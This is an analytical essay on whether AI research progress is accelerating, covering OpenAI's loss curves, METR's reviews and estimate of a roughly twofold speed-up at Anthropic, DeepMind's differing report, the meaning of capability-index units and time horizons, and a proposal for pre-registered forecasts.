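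Nobody seems to have published a forecast of this break. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information explains it well enough. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the problems were fixed, the company could quickly apply all that research and the chips it had accumulated, in a few steps. If this is right, much of the acceleration is catching up and should fade. The explanation is reasonable, but gw offered it after seeing the chart.

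Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, because OpenAI has little private code to test on and newer models are trained more on code. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which can affect the loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that measuring loss on code instead of ordinary web pages made little difference for open models. This makes the worry about code less serious but doesn't settle it for OpenAI's models.

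Anthropic published its own curve in December. Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next. According to Techkoll, METR found in its comparison that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

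The article also compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists these approximate figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the Epoch index rose by 22 points while loss barely moved. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scored below o1 and o3 on the index. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell suddenly, but according to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in the Epoch index or in a similar index of its own. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens to think, and that OpenAI's progress has come from different mixtures of lower loss and better use of those tokens at different times.

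Ivanov tried to separate these contributions in 19 open reasoning models. At a fixed loss, their scores on the Epoch index rose by about 6.9 points a year, roughly half the rate of the best open models overall. A formula that used only loss and release date accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. But the release date stands in for whatever companies learned to do after pretraining in those eighteen months, so the formula can't predict what they will learn next.

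### A factor of two at Anthropic

An AI company arguing that its next model is safe must address how fast AI is speeding up its own development. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument in May and judged it did not adequately support the conclusion.

Much of the problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, including its own later tests.

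The most telling criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Anthropic looked for full automation, found none, and took that as reassuring. An agreed account of how research speeds up would have made this omission hard to miss.

Anthropic's policy from July 2026 set a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*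 (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then tried to measure the pace directly. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, or about two years of earlier progress in one, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

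Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the speed-up, but is much less sure of its estimate that about 80 percent of it came from AI help. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

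The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may have gotten the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI help had added a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. METR accepts that other factors probably mattered more than AI help in late 2025, so the disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then. The public evidence doesn't settle this, and the answer matters because AI help might compound, while a late start with reinforcement learning would not.

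Few people expected a doubling. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI help was probably too small to speed up progress much. The best advance forecast may have been AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI gradually takes over AI research. Mowshowitz puts the measured speed-up several months ahead of that scenario.

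### Why Google DeepMind saw no speed-up

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment.

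A calculation by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, suggests how both companies could be right. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the Anthropic report, reasons backwards from a doubled pace:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If only the methods speed up, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3.
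2. Finding methods takes researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, the researchers' speed-up must be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Ideas get harder to find, so after some months of fast progress the figure has to be higher still, perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close. Under the same assumptions, if AI made researchers twice as fast, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast and total progress would be about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. A change that small could be lost in the noise of an index, so DeepMind's staff might have had a good deal of help from AI without the company seeing it in the trend.

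Then, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have been using the term more broadly than the October report did, or things may have changed since. Outsiders can't tell which without a shared definition and figures.

Cotra also notes that naively extrapolating Anthropic's acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. The measured trend alone doesn't support that conclusion, which also requires the gains to compound, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

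### What is a point of capability worth?

A claim that progress has doubled requires a way to tell that one gain is twice as large as another. A thermometer allows this for temperature because a degree is the same amount anywhere on the scale, but it isn't clear that a point on a capability index represents the same amount of capability anywhere on the index.

Epoch AI's mathematics index is one such scale. Each model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the model's chance of answering correctly depends on the gap between them. On a typical question, a model has a 50 percent chance if its ability equals the difficulty, 73 percent if its ability is one unit higher, and 88 percent if it is two units higher. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so the unit has a definite meaning. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5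 gets 150.

But the meaning of such a scale depends on the questions it includes. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale to estimate how fast the price of AI was falling at a given level of quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it shifted the estimated rate of price change by two-thirds of its original size. So the scale ranked the models reliably but did not reliably measure the distances between them, which every claim about acceleration depends on.

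Loss measures how far a model can compress text, so it has a proper unit, but not one of usefulness. Ivanov points out that a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite loss and could still be extremely capable.

Time horizons use the most natural unit, an hour of skilled human work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on METR's estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

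Test tasks may also differ from real work that takes the same amount of time. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

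Naam's more damaging finding is that the 33-fold gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. A constant gap would be harmless, since builders could correct for it. Naam discusses objections, including that staff may set tasks that are impossible for anyone. Still, if he is right, the forecasts of a builder who planned around benchmark hours would become less accurate every month.

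Builders care most about how much faster their research goes, but that is also hard to measure. METR (2026) warns that staff surveys need great caution and that the eightfold increase in code Anthropic reported is difficult to convert into an estimate of progress.

### A record that would settle it

People who think trends are enough could test this the way weather forecasters do, by publishing many forecasts in advance and counting how often they come true. If they give 80 percent ranges, about 16 of every 20 results should fall within them.

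Twenty correct forecasts in a year when the trend held steady would prove very little, though. If a trend held for two years and then changed pace, someone who extended it one month ahead, every month, would be right almost every time and would miss only the change, when a builder most needs the warning. So the track record would have to cover several changes in pace, and the forecasts would have to look far enough ahead to leave time to act, which means at least three months for a company that takes three months to test a model.

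The forecasts would also have to name capabilities, as in "By June a model will be able to take over this part of our research, with no more than this much help." Such a forecast is harder to write than "The index will reach 180 by June," but far more useful. The index forecast is easy to score but doesn't help anyone decide what to guard against.

AI companies could deposit forecasts of a new model's performance with an outside evaluator before each training run, then publish the forecasts and results once the model is released. They could start almost immediately, because at least one company already makes such forecasts. Anthropic showed METR its internal forecasts of how a future model would perform.

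The evaluator should collect two competing sets of forecasts from people who know nothing about the training run. One set would extend the latest trend. The other would come from an explicit model of what causes progress. In February 2026, for example, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa used an eight-parameter model to predict that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032. AI 2027 shows why one accurate forecast isn't enough. It came close on the research speed-up, but Naam calculates that the task lengths it forecast were more than a hundred times those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data.

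If the extended trend did as well as the other forecasts, even when the pace changed, builders could plan by extending trends alone. If the causal models did better when the pace changed, finding out what drives growth would be worth the effort. If only the company's own staff foresaw the changes, because they knew which new training method they were about to try, regulators and others outside the company would need that information before the training run began.
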